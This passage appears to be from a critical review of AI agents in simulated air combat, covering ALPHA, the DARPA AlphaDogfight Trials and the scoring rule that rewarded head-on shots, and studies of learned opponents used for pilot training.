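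Some of ALPHA's advantage may have come from speed. On one core of an ordinary processor, it could read its sensors and revise its plans for four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds. Ernest, Cohen and colleagues put human visual reaction time at 150 to 300 milliseconds, not counting time to think or coordinate with a wingman. A fraction of a second probably matters less when missiles take half a minute to arrive than in a dogfight. But managing four aircraft at once without delay is an advantage at any distance, even if the program's tactics are no better than a human pilot's.

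### The handicaps and the later tests

The descriptions of ALPHA's aircraft in the paper and the university's press release seem to conflict. In the paper, both sides' aircraft have identical mechanical performance, but Reilly writes in the press release that ALPHA could win even with deliberate handicaps in speed, turning, missiles and sensors.

The likeliest explanation is that the release also covers later tests. Reilly mentions the handicaps in connection with other experts who fought ALPHA after Lee's first encounter. Ernest likewise told the technology site Digital Trends, for *Tactical AI beats a US Air Force colonel in a dogfighting simulation* (2016), that ALPHA had won with severe handicaps against "other pilots". (Despite the headline, these were long-range fights.)

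Air & Space Forces Magazine reported details that Ernest gave at a conference in London in November 2016. By then, twelve fighter pilots had flown with and against ALPHA. Its aircraft could turn at no more than 1.9 g, while a modern fighter can manage about 9 g, and their top speed was 200 knots lower than that of the pilots' aircraft. They also had shorter-range missiles and no airborne radar support. ALPHA still won numerous fights, some with four aircraft against two and some with two against two.

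These tests address some of the objections to Lee's assessment because they involved more people, and ALPHA had no numerical advantage in the two-against-two fights. But Ernest warned the audience, "This is not reality," and he gave no total number of fights and no breakdown by pilot or team size. Without those figures, "numerous wins" doesn't establish a win rate or rule out losses.

### Pilots who fly strangely on purpose

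Ernest, Cohen and colleagues, who developed ALPHA, warn that human pilots might fly in strange, inefficient or even suicidal ways just to confuse or exploit it. ALPHA trained against the baseline controller and versions of itself, so such flying could be quite unlike anything it had encountered.

The worry is reasonable because a pilot in a simulator can try a suicidal manoeuvre without risking death, and a pilot with a wingman could sacrifice one aircraft to set up a shot for the other. ALPHA's training opponents came from a program designed to fight sensibly, so they were unlikely to use such tactics.

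In response, Psibernetix built a simple interface that let people at the company fly against ALPHA, and adjusted the agent based on the results. The testers had what the developers call a "modest, but reasonable" degree of control over two opposing aircraft. The paper does not describe the testers' skill, how long they played or which weaknesses they found. Such testing can remove the flaws that testers happen to find, but each correction changes the agent slightly, so someone has to search it for flaws again. Neither Lee's flights nor the later ones are described as a deliberate attempt to break ALPHA with bizarre flying.

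### What happened to the promised results

Ernest, Cohen and colleagues called their findings preliminary and promised formal results in later publications, along with more thorough tests against people. No such results appear to have been made public, possibly in part because the work was for the Air Force. In 2016, *UC Grad Beats Air Force In Simulated Sparring Match*, a report by the Cincinnati radio station WVXU, described the details as "somewhat secretive".

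Later claims about ALPHA were nevertheless stronger. The French defence and electronics company Thales bought Psibernetix and said in its announcement (EDR Magazine, *Thales Acquires Psibernetix for Decisive Technologies in Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) that ALPHA had "consistently defeated the world's top pilots", but gave no figures. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) call ALPHA "super-human" against expert pilots, but cite only the 2016 paper for this, which had one named assessor and an unknown number of fights.

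Thales now sells the method mainly as a way to build AI whose decisions people can inspect. In April 2026 the company opened a workspace at the University of Cincinnati to develop it further, according to NAFIPS, a North American society for research on fuzzy systems. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range, the kind ALPHA simulated, as the next step for AI systems that already fly real aircraft in mock dogfights.

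A program called a model checker can test whether readable rules ever break a stated requirement, for every possible input, which a record of wins cannot show. Ernest, Arnett and Phillips used one on a small agent that controlled a tank and several soldiers in the video game StarCraft II. After training, the agent broke three of their four requirements, and the checker produced examples of how. The researchers corrected the rules until the checker proved that the agent met all four. One requirement was that the tank must never fire when its shot would also hit a friendly soldier. The agent that obeyed it held its fire at a critical moment and lost the battle. The proofs covered the agent's rules but not how the game would unfold, so they could not rule out that an opponent had a trick for beating the agent.

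## Staged tournaments: the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020

Much more is public about the AlphaDogfight Trials than about ALPHA. Eight teams built agents to fly a simulated fighter in one-on-one gun fights. In three events between November 2019 and August 2020, the agents first fought opponents the organisers had built, and later each other. The winner, Falco, then beat an F-16 pilot 5–0. The runner-up, PHANG-MAN, also beat a pilot 5–0.

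### Eight teams and a ladder of opponents

DARPA chose the teams from a larger pool and offered no prize money (DARPA, 2019). The teams ranged from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin to a university research institute and small companies such as Heron Systems, the developer of Falco. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Lockheed's PHANG-MAN, describes some entries as rule-based and others as fully learned. DeMay and colleagues do not break down the results by type of entry, but the two best agents were learned.

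The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the events. It built the simulation on JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an aircraft moves. The agents controlled the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle directly, issuing up to 50 commands per simulated second, so they had to learn to fly as well as fight. They flew an F-15C in the first trial and an F-16 in the other two.

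In the F-16 simulation, each aircraft started with a health of 1. It lost if its health reached zero or it went below the hard deck, a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet. If both aircraft survived for 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

APL also built a ladder of opponents, from a target that did nothing to an agent trained by self-play.

| Opponent | How it flew | What APL meant it to represent |
|---|---|---|
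| Zombie | Straight and level at a fixed speed | A cruise missile |
| Rosie | Small changes of height and speed at set times | A simple turning fight |
| BUD FSM | A state machine that recognised the situation and gave a scripted response | A novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | A policy learned through self-play | An expert pilot |

APL chose the labels "novice" and "expert". DeMay and colleagues report no fights between pilots and these agents, so the trials do not show how much harder Falco was for a pilot to beat than BUD FSM. APL also gave the teams its agents to train against before the first trial, so a good score against them shows that a team could prepare for a known opponent, which is easier than beating an unfamiliar one.

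### Results against the organisers' agents

At the first trial, in November 2019, many entries flew into the ground or flew away instead of fighting, according to Colonel Dan Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager, in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot*. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020) reports that the agents performed much better at the second trial, in January 2020, against a more capable APL opponent. It is hard to say how much they improved, because DARPA gave no win rates for either trial and both the aircraft and the opponent changed in between.

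The third trial, in August 2020, ranked eight entries. On the first day, each entry fought five APL agents. On the second, every pair of entries fought 20 times. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that the first day counted for 20 per cent of the score and the second for 80 per cent. Heron came first on both days. Lockheed came sixth against APL's agents but second against the other entries.

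Lockheed's two rankings suggest that results against a standard set of opponents are a poor guide to results against strong ones. The ranking against APL's agents combines results from all five, so it does not show which ones Lockheed's agent struggled against. Perspecta Labs' agent did badly on both days. It tried to flee from APL's self-play agent, then used the same tactic against the other entries, and finished last.

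The top four met in a knockout on the third day, with 20 fights per match from starting positions that favoured neither side.

| Match | Kills |
|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin against PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semi-final: Heron Systems against Aurora Flight Sciences | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems against Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |

The kills in the semi-finals do not add up to 20, presumably because some fights were draws. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Falco against other programs. Falco fought rival entries 180 times over the last two days, so at least 33 of the 213 kills must have been against APL's agents or in earlier events. The total therefore includes some easy opponents, unlike the 16–4 result in the final.

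### How the scoring rule rewarded head-on attacks

The aircraft had no simulated bullets. Instead, each had an invisible cone in front of its nose, 3,000 feet long and extending one degree to either side of the centre line. An opponent inside the cone lost health automatically at a rate that depended only on d, the distance between the aircraft in feet:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000.

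At other distances the damage was zero.

| Distance | Damage per second | Time to destroy an undamaged aircraft | Width of the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 1.0 | 1.0 seconds | 17 feet |
| 1,000 feet | 0.8 | 1.25 seconds | 35 feet |
| 2,000 feet | 0.4 | 2.5 seconds | 70 feet |
| 2,500 feet | 0.2 | 5.0 seconds | 87 feet |

An agent that held its aim at 1,000 feet did twice as much damage per second as one at 2,000 feet, but had to keep the target within a cone half as wide. Precise aim at close range therefore gave an advantage. A head-on shot did as much damage as one from behind, because the damage formula did not include the direction of the shot.

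In a head-on pass, the damage rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 per second as the distance falls from 3,000 feet to 500, so it averages 0.5 per second. If the aircraft approach each other at v feet per second, they are in range for 2,500/v seconds, and perfect aim does 1,250/v damage. At 1,000 feet per second, or about 300 knots for each aircraft, the damage is 1.25, more than enough to destroy the opponent. At 400 knots each, it is 0.93, not quite enough to destroy it.

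Both aircraft can shoot during a head-on pass, so a small difference in aim can decide the fight. Suppose they approach at 1,000 feet per second, and one agent stays on target the whole time while the other is on target 80 per cent of the time. The first destroys the second after 2.2 seconds, which counts as a clear win even though it has lost 80 per cent of its own health by then.

Getting behind the opponent takes longer than attacking head-on, and an agent that tries it must first survive the head-on pass. The reward supplied with APL's simulator also favoured speed, because it averaged the opponent's damage over 300 seconds. A sudden kill after 10 seconds earned about 0.97, and one after 150 seconds earned 0.5. An agent that was destroyed earned nothing. Teams could write their own rewards, as Lockheed did.

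### Falco and its league

Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, reports that Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, said the agents differed in their rewards, control methods and neural network designs, and he credited this variety with making Falco robust. He did not mention any agents trained specifically to find Falco's weaknesses, so this may have been a league only in the looser sense of a varied pool of opponents.

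Heron said Falco had learned from at least four billion training examples, which the article equates to 30 years of flying. Thirty years is just under a billion seconds, so the examples were probably single moments of flight rather than whole dogfights.

Falco issued about 10 commands per second, while many rivals seemed to issue 50. Bell said the lower rate made its flying smoother and helped it keep an opponent inside the narrow cone. He also told Sandboxx News (*AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*) that Falco would attack at the merge, where the two aircraft first pass each other, if it estimated a 51 per cent chance of a kill. That makes sense in a tournament, but few pilots would accept a risk of death anywhere near 49 per cent.

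### PHANG-MAN and its three policies

Lockheed divided PHANG-MAN's task among three learned policies and trained a fourth, the policy selector, to choose among them. The selector chose a policy 10 times a second, and the chosen policy issued 50 commands a second.

- The control-zone policy tried to get behind the opponent, into a position from which the opponent could not shake it off.
- The aggressive shooter attacked from any direction and preferred close shots that did the most damage.
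- The conservative shooter valued shots equally at all distances and tried harder to avoid being hit from far away.

Each policy took up to a month to train, and the selector up to a week. The selector first trained against easy scripted agents. Once it was winning more often than losing, Lockheed added earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, the individual policies and imitations of rival entries. PHANG-MAN trained against 30 opponents in all, in addition to self-play, and more often faced those it did poorly against.

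Pope and colleagues compared 13 versions of the agent in 100 fights each against three opponents. These are some of their totals.

| Version | Main features | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two policies | 157 | 105 |
| 6 | Two policies, one of them new and the other retrained | 169 | 74 |
| 7 | Three policies and a new reward for the selector | 181 | 70 |
| 9a | Three policies, selector trained for 5 days | 185 | 69 |
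| 9b | Same as 9a, trained for 6 days | 191 | 57 |
| 10 | Selector rewarded only for gunshots given and avoided | 150 | 59 |

Version 9b had the best record, and Lockheed entered it in the final event. The comparison shows clear progress from the first version, but it is weak evidence of what caused that progress, because several things often changed at once. One extra day of training improved the balance of wins and losses by 18, slightly more than the step from version 6 to version 7, which added a third policy. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

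The three test opponents were PHANG-MAN's first version and two of its own policies. Lockheed chose them because they resembled earlier versions of rival agents. Tests against them could easily miss a weakness they shared with PHANG-MAN, as the final later showed.

Lockheed also found that the same fight could end differently on different computers. Identical networks running on different graphics processors produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. With 50 commands issued each second, these differences sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. Lockheed solved this by retraining the policies with truncated numbers.

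### Why PHANG-MAN lost the final

PHANG-MAN was usually destroyed in the first head-on exchange, but often left Falco with little health. It landed 7 per cent more shots than Falco, but from farther away, so each did less damage on average. Within 800 feet, where shots do the most damage (0.88 per second), PHANG-MAN tended to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Falco kept shooting.

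Pope and colleagues suspect that two training decisions hurt PHANG-MAN's performance. They had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to give the agent more practice at shooting and being shot at. As a result, it learned to prepare for the next pass, which often never came in the contest. They also left the opponent's health out of the agent's observations and rewards, so it could not detect when one more shot would win and sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go.

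Bell emphasised aim instead. He said both agents did damage when they flew nose to nose, but Lockheed's aircraft kept drifting off target for fractions of a second. The two explanations are compatible, because an agent can land more shots overall but fewer at close range.

When PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it could usually gain and keep a better position. Falco was clearly better under this scoring rule, but PHANG-MAN might have won the final if head-on shots had been less effective.

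### The two 5–0 victories over pilots

Falco's human opponent, call sign "Banger", had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. He had watched Falco's earlier matches, and he flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. The five fights began from neutral positions at different altitudes and lasted about ten minutes in total.

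Falco won the first four fights quickly with shots at the merge. A Navy squadron commander who analysed the match in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counted 15 valid uses of the gun by Falco and none by Banger. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* says Banger lasted longer with each fight, so he may have been learning, although he never hit Falco.

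PHANG-MAN won its five fights with shots from head-on and from the side, and by exploiting mistakes that cost the pilot his position. Pope and colleagues identify the pilot only as a graduate of the same instructor course, so he may or may not have been Banger. They do not report how long the fights lasted or how each one went.

PHANG-MAN was a much weaker agent than Falco under these rules, yet a pilot still won no fights against it. This suggests that the pilots' defeats did not depend on an ability unique to Falco, and that conditions common to both matches may have played a large part. Neither match was long enough to establish a high win rate, since five straight wins support a lower bound of only 55 per cent.

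### The fifth fight

According to Verdict, Banger said before his last fight with Falco that the standard techniques were not working and that he would "change it up a little bit". The fight lasted much longer than the others. The published accounts agree that he changed tactics and still lost, but describe the change differently.

DeMay and colleagues write that Banger survived the early merges through aggressive out-of-plane manoeuvres, which in their account were a defence against Falco's aim. When two aircraft are turning in roughly the same plane, a pilot who climbs or dives out of it makes it harder for the opponent to keep a narrow cone on target.

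In Aviation Week's account, Banger took the fight down to the hard deck, the minimum altitude. Bell said that in earlier trials Heron's agents had gone below it almost 50 per cent of the time in defensive situations, which counted as a loss. Heron had made eliminating these crashes its main goal for the third trial. Bell believed Banger was trying to exploit the old flaw, and said "thankfully we didn't hard-deck".

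The two accounts probably describe different parts of the same fight. The Navy commander saw a long turning fight at 9 g close to the minimum altitude, which could have followed the out-of-plane manoeuvres. It is less clear whether Banger meant to make Falco crash. He had watched the earlier matches, and one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day, so he may well have seen agents crash this way. But pilots often dive to regain speed after hard turns, so the fight could have ended up near the minimum altitude without his planning it.

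The episode shows that a learned agent can fight well and still have a simple, serious flaw. If Heron's agent had still crashed in half of its defensive situations, a pilot who could put it on the defensive would have had a good chance of winning without firing a shot. Heron found the flaw in time and corrected it through training. Janes reports that the company replayed its agent's flights and held debriefs with a subcontractor to identify problems.

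However, the fifth fight was a weak test of the correction, because the old crashes happened when the agent was on the defensive and Banger never got into a position to shoot at Falco. Falco flew safely near the hard deck while at least holding even, but it might have done worse with an opponent behind it. The correction is also little evidence of whether Falco had other flaws that Heron's league and rivals had not revealed.

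### How much the simulation helped Falco

The simulator gave each agent, including Falco, its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and rate of turn, with no sensor noise. APL tried to give Banger similar information through displays in his headset, including a marker showing where the opponent was, but he still had to look at the displays and interpret them. An F-35 instructor told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of dogfighting is perceiving what the opponent is doing, especially the small changes that signal the next move. Falco received those changes as numbers. This was probably one of its largest advantages, since holding a target within a one-degree cone depends on knowing exactly where it is.

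The simplified gun also helped Falco, which only had to point its nose at the opponent. A real pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target and decide when to fire. The Navy commander estimates that a head-on merge leaves about three seconds to aim and shoot while avoiding a collision, and calls the shot low-probability, but in the simulation it was the most reliable way to win.

Pilots also learn not to take that shot, because training rules forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other or to shoot from nearly head-on. Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the match, and Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponents. Banger said he might not be comfortable flying into such positions, and that the agent exploited this. The rules would not apply in a war, so Falco's freedom from them is partly a real advantage. But as the Center for Public Integrity points out,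 a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

The absence of g-forces, on the other hand, helped Banger, who could turn at 9 g without straining to stay conscious. The Navy commander recalls going home for a nap after holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge. Banger could also learn during the match, while Falco could not. Falco stayed within the F-16's limits, so it did not win by making turns that would break a real aircraft.

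Together, the perfect information, the simplified gun and the pilot's safety habits could explain much of the result in the first four fights. They explain less of the fifth, which Falco won after a long turning fight. The Navy commander was impressed by how efficiently Falco managed its speed and height, as well as by its shooting. This is the best evidence in the match that Falco could do more than win head-on exchanges, but it comes from a single fight.

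These results date from 2020, when the agents were at most about a year old. Javorsek said that the AI had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment", and learned agents first flew a real dogfight in September 2023, in the X-62A test aircraft, according to Fortune (2024). Aviation Today (2020) reports that the AlphaDogfight agents also flew against Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps pilots in a laboratory, but gives no scores. After the final, DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where other pilots could try to beat the agents, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

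## Studies with pilots in training simulators

A match like Falco's can show that an agent beats a pilot, but an air force choosing a training opponent also needs to know whether its pilots improve more against a learned opponent than against a scripted one. No published study appears to have measured this. Researchers have asked pilots what they want from an opponent, and in two projects pilots fought both learned and scripted opponents in the same simulator. Several other papers describe systems that could support such a comparison but report no results with pilots.

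### What pilots want from an opponent

Källström, Granlund and Heintz, in *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents*, interviewed three experienced pilots and then surveyed 25 from the Swedish Air Force and the aircraft maker Saab. The 25 pilots rated the importance of nine statements about computer-controlled aircraft from 1 (low) to 10 (high), separately for three stages of training. Basic training teaches pilots who already fly one type of aircraft to operate another. Tactical procedure training covers sensors, data links and weapons in typical combat situations. In mission training, teams practise whole operations.

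| Property of the agent | Basic training | Tactical procedures | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can behave in a fixed, repeatable way | Important | Important | Important, with more disagreement |
| Challenges the trainee | Low | High | High |
| Performs realistically, mistakes included | Fairly low | High | High |
| Can explain its behaviour afterwards | High | High | High |

The pilots saw little need for challenging opponents in basic training. In the interviews they explained that unpredictable behaviour can distract someone who is still learning a new sensor, so a target on a fixed route may be enough. They valued surprise more as training advanced. This can be compatible with the wish for repeatable behaviour, because the statement was only that agents should be *able* to behave repeatably, and an instructor may want an exact repeat in one exercise and variety in the next.

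The survey records what a small group of pilots thought they needed. It measures neither their performance nor the quality of any existing agent.

### Why the strongest opponent can be a poor trainer

Pilots told Källström and colleagues that a training opponent should not be perfect. Human role-players adapt to the trainee and sometimes make small mistakes on purpose for the trainee to notice and exploit. Training an agent only to win tends to remove such mistakes.

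Källström and colleagues also recommend varying the opponents, partly so that trainees cannot exploit deficiencies in the software. It can still be useful for opponents to make mistakes, because some flaws are worth learning to exploit. Learning to take advantage of an enemy who fires too early should help a trainee against people, but learning that a particular program always brakes when someone closes from behind helps only against that program. Exploitability does not distinguish between these flaws, since it depends only on how much an adversary can gain from them.

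Training against an unexploitable opponent can leave a trainee's mistakes undetected. A trainee who always plays rock against the unexploitable rock-paper-scissors agent does as well on average as anyone else, so the results don't reveal the dangerous habit. Air combat is more complex, and an equilibrium policy there would still punish many blunders, but not necessarily every habit that a real enemy could exploit.

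A simpler problem is that an opponent can be too strong to be useful for training. Falco won most of its fights against Banger at the first pass, so a trainee facing it would get little practice at the later stages of a fight. Aptima's *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees* states that opponents provide poor training if they dominate the trainee or are too weak. The company EpiSci restricted its agent to behaviour useful for beginners when the agent fought a pilot in a real aircraft.

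The pilots in the Swedish survey also wanted opponents, especially in mission training, to follow a given doctrine (an air force's established way of fighting). An agent that discovers better tactics than the expected enemy uses may win more often but prepare pilots poorly for fighting that enemy.

Källström and colleagues suggest keeping separate scores for goals such as gaining a good position, staying undetected, hitting the target and saving missiles. A formula would combine the scores into one reward, and the opponent's behavior would depend on the weights. Weighting hits most heavily should produce an aggressive opponent, and weighting staying undetected most heavily should produce a cautious one. They also propose including the trainee's learning needs in the reward. They did not test this design on trainees.

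### An opponent that went on learning

The most direct comparison of learned and scripted opponents predates ALPHA. In *Adaptive CGF for pilots training in air combat simulation* (2012), Teng, Tan and colleagues had trainee and veteran pilots fly one-on-one dogfights against two computer opponents. One followed fixed rules based on doctrine. The other started with the same rules but kept learning as it fought the pilots.

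The agent in *Adaptive computer-generated forces for simulator-based training* (Teng, Tan and Teow, 2013) used reinforcement learning to choose among known air combat manoeuvres, and adjusted how often it tried something new according to its recent success. If it had won 80 per cent of its recent fights, that rate moved towards 20 per cent, and if it had won only 10 per cent, the rate moved towards 90 per cent.

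The pilots did not know which opponent was which. The learning agent gained a temporary advantage over the trainees but did worse against a veteran. On a questionnaire about how predictable, intelligent, skilful, challenging, adaptive and aggressive each opponent seemed, the trainees correctly matched the learning agent to the more desirable qualities. The veterans noticed only some learning.

These experiments recorded how pilots fared against the opponents but did not test whether the pilots became better at fighting anyone else. The agent soon outperformed the scripted opponent, but it would have needed many more sessions to match the human pilots. Teng, Tan and Teow conclude that results against a rule-based opponent can differ markedly from results against people on the same task. This is a reason for caution about any agent tested only against simulated opponents.

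The rule for experimenting may have added to the difficulty. Against a veteran who wins nearly every fight, the agent would spend most of its time trying new things, and a pilot can fly only a limited number of fights. An opponent that learns during use could in principle adapt to a trick that would keep working indefinitely against a frozen agent, but instructors would find its behavior harder to predict.

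### Dutch pilots against written and generated opponents

In *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) compared machine-generated opponents with professionally written ones in four-against-four fights beyond visual range. The professionals had written four opposing teams as finite state machines. Toubman split these into separate rules and added variants with small changes, such as a left turn instead of a right turn. A method called dynamic scripting then learned which versions worked best by giving each rule a weight and adjusting it according to the results of the fights in which the program used that rule.

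Each generated team fought 40 simulated battles against one scripted enemy formation and then 40 against another. It received a reward of 1 for defeating the whole enemy team and 0 otherwise. The program then kept the version of each rule with the highest weight. The generated opponents were learned only in a limited sense, because optimisation chose among rules that people had written or slightly altered. Results for these opponents may not apply to a neural network trained from scratch.

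An early version of the method produced opponents that looked indecisive. If one of their aircraft was attacking an enemy while another enemy attacked it, small movements could make it switch back and forth between attack and defence. Toubman thought this might be quite effective in automated fights, but considered it too unlike human behaviour for use with pilots, and changed the method to produce state machines like those of the professionals.

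Sixteen serving F-16 pilots of the Royal Netherlands Air Force flew against the opponents in teams of four, with a former pilot standing in for one who had to leave. They met the eight opposing teams in random order and did not know who or what had written them. Five other F-16 pilots, all qualified weapons instructors, then rated recordings of the fights on a nine-item form that Toubman had developed with four former instructors. They scored the first eight items from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the ninth from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

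| What the assessors rated | Written opponents | Generated opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced the pilots to change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | Equivalent |
| Forced them to change how they used their missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | Equivalent |
| Came close enough to affect the pilots' tactics | 3.18 | 3.92 | Generated higher |
| Kept the pilots from firing without being threatened | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
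| Reacted to the pilots' positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | Equivalent |
| Reacted to the pilots' weapon engagement zone | 2.75 | 3.33 | Generated higher |
| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
| Tested the pilots' tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

"Equivalent" has a technical meaning here. An ordinary statistical test starts by assuming that two averages are the same, so a small study that finds no difference proves little. An equivalence test starts by assuming that they differ by at least a margin δ, and looks for evidence against that. Toubman calculated the margin as

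δ = 4.58 × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how much they vary, and n is the average number of ratings in each group. For the first item, s was about 0.89 and n was 26, which gives a margin of 0.80. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.64 to 0.21. The whole interval lies between −0.80 and 0.80, so the test found the two kinds of opponent equivalent.

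The margins for the six equivalent items were wide, ranging from 0.59 to 0.94 on a scale where one point separates "sometimes" from "often". The formula also allows a larger difference when the ratings vary more. The results therefore rule out large differences on those six items but do not rule out moderate ones. The evidence is also limited because the roughly 50 completed forms covered only 16 recordings, from two teams of pilots, and the assessors agreed with one another only moderately.

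Toubman did not ask the instructors which opponents they preferred or which they thought were machine-generated, so the study cannot show whether they could tell them apart. The last item comes closest to measuring preference, and on it the written opponents scored slightly higher, but within the margin. One assessor, who did not know which opponents were generated, said that some of the generated opponents' manoeuvres were interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to bring no direct tactical advantage. This single comment is weak evidence that the difference was sometimes visible.

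The study measured how the opponents appeared to experts, not how well the pilots fought or whether they improved. Toubman considered measuring the pilots' improvement but dropped the idea because it would have required choosing a suitable task, set of performance measures and training schedule.

### What opinions leave out about robustness

The blind design and outside assessors make Toubman's ratings more independent than Lee's assessment of ALPHA. But Lee fought the same agent repeatedly, while the Dutch teams generally met each opponent only once. A flaw that takes a pilot three or four fights to discover would probably not appear in any of the recordings, so an opponent that a simple trick would beat could still look intelligent to the assessors.

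Ratings also depend on who is fighting the opponent. In a trial run, two instructors told Toubman that they could not judge how intelligent the opponents were, or how well the opponents tested the pilots, without knowing the pilots' experience. Toubman therefore gave the assessors this information. The same policy might severely test a new wingman but be easy for a weapons instructor to beat.

A survey of what pilots want, such as the Swedish one, is even less of a test of robustness. It can show demand for a challenging opponent, but not that any learned agent would remain challenging after 50 fights.

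A more direct test would have the same pilots fight a frozen learned agent and a scripted one many times each, in random order, with instructions to look for exploits. If pilots needed five fights to find a reliable way to beat the script and 50 to find one against the learned agent, that would show a gain in robustness. If they found both after five, the learned agent's initial wins would matter much less. Neither Toubman nor Källström and colleagues ran such a test.

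### People working alongside learned agents

Källström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people and learned agents were on the same side. Three defending aircraft, controlled by the agents, had to intercept three scripted intruders and escort them out of protected airspace. The defenders shared a reward that was highest when each intruder had a defender close to it, so it was usually best for each defender to take a different intruder.

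Each agent observed the relative positions of the other aircraft over the last four seconds and chose once a second whether to turn or fly straight. Training took 90,000 simulated ten-minute episodes, or about 1.7 years of flying. The researchers then moved the agents to a more crowded scenario and replaced one agent with a person using a joystick. The three participants were simulator engineers. Two had extensive experience as pilots, but none had been a fighter pilot.

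Each person flew five runs. The mixed teams succeeded in 12 of 15 runs (80 per cent), the same rate as teams made up only of agents. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent, so the equal percentages do not show that the teams were equally good. The mixed teams earned slightly higher rewards.

When two aircraft started towards the same intruder, people resolved the conflict faster than the agents did. The agents did not always detect that a person had already chosen a target, or determine which aircraft was better placed to continue. The agents' observations included positions but not the others' chosen targets, and Källström and colleagues suggest adding that information. The agents also turned far more often than the people, probably because the reward did not penalise unnecessary manoeuvres.

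This experiment measured human performance in cooperation with agents, so it is only indirectly relevant to opponents. It also had very few participants. The agents had trained only with other agents and had trouble coordinating with people, which shows that a policy can work well with its training partners and still respond poorly to a person's choices.

### The Not-So-Grand Challenge

Under a modestly funded programme called the Not-So-Grand Challenge, the US Air Force Research Laboratory invited several companies to build artificial enemy pilots and compared the resulting agents on a common testbed. It later set out to match different agents to different training tasks.

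Freeman, Watz and Bennett (2019) explain in *A testbed for developing & evaluating AI pilots* why the laboratory wanted a common testbed. Developers usually tested their agents in a few fixed scenarios, and the agents failed unpredictably when trainees did something those scenarios didn't cover. Trainees are supposed to experiment and make mistakes, so the agents failed just when a responsive opponent would have been most useful.

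The testbed ran many simulated fights at high speed while varying the aircraft's weapons, fuel and starting positions. It scored the agents automatically and stored data from every developer's fights for all the developers to use. It also calculated tactical information that an agent would otherwise need its own software to work out, such as whether it was inside the enemy's weapon engagement zone. Eight American companies were using it in 2019. The opponents in these tests were also computer programs, which Freeman and colleagues describe as unusually responsive. Experienced military aviators were to assess the agents later that year.

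Aptima, which helped run the programme, described the seven agents' results after two years as uneven. An agent that is poor overall can still be the best for a particular lesson, so the company proposed choosing among them. In 2021 it won a four-year contract worth more than $5.2 million to manage seven developers and build software that would sort the agents into categories and pair them with trainees in suitable scenarios. Nextgov's *Inside the Air Force Training Program that Will Pit Human Pilots Against AI* (2021) calls this software an "automated librarian".

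Under the proposal, no single agent has to be good at everything. Switching between agents could also make it harder for trainees to rely on one exploit, much as drawing a policy at random makes a mixture of policies harder to exploit. That benefit would disappear if the librarian always chose the same agent for the same exercise.

The contract period would have ended around 2025, but there appears to be no public comparison of trainees who used the system with trainees who fought scripted opponents. The published accounts describe how the laboratory intended to compare and select agents, and include no measurements of human performance.

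### Systems that still need a study with pilots

In *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023) proposed training an agent by self-play in a Brazilian Air Force simulator, then having real pilots fight it and comparing their performance. The agent would choose among six tactics, such as engaging a target, retreating, firing, or guiding a missile already in flight. The two-page paper contains no results, and no report of the pilot comparison appears to have been published.

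Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) dealt with part of the engineering problem in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* by connecting learned agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations already use. They trained the agents elsewhere because VR-Forces did not support the training. VR-Forces sends the agents each aircraft's position, orientation and speed, and the agents send back either commands or their own aircraft's new position. People can fly with or against the agents from a simulator cockpit.

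In the study by Selmonaj and colleagues, each agent has one policy for attacking, one for getting behind an enemy and one for escaping, and a fourth policy that chooses among them. The agents won 80 per cent of simulated fights between teams of ten, against enemies that chose at random, attacking 40 per cent of the time, manoeuvring for position 40 per cent and fleeing 20 per cent. The agents could therefore beat opponents who switched tactics without regard to the situation, which a skilled pilot would not do. The study shows that the connection works, but it reports no human performance and leaves feedback from real pilots to future work.

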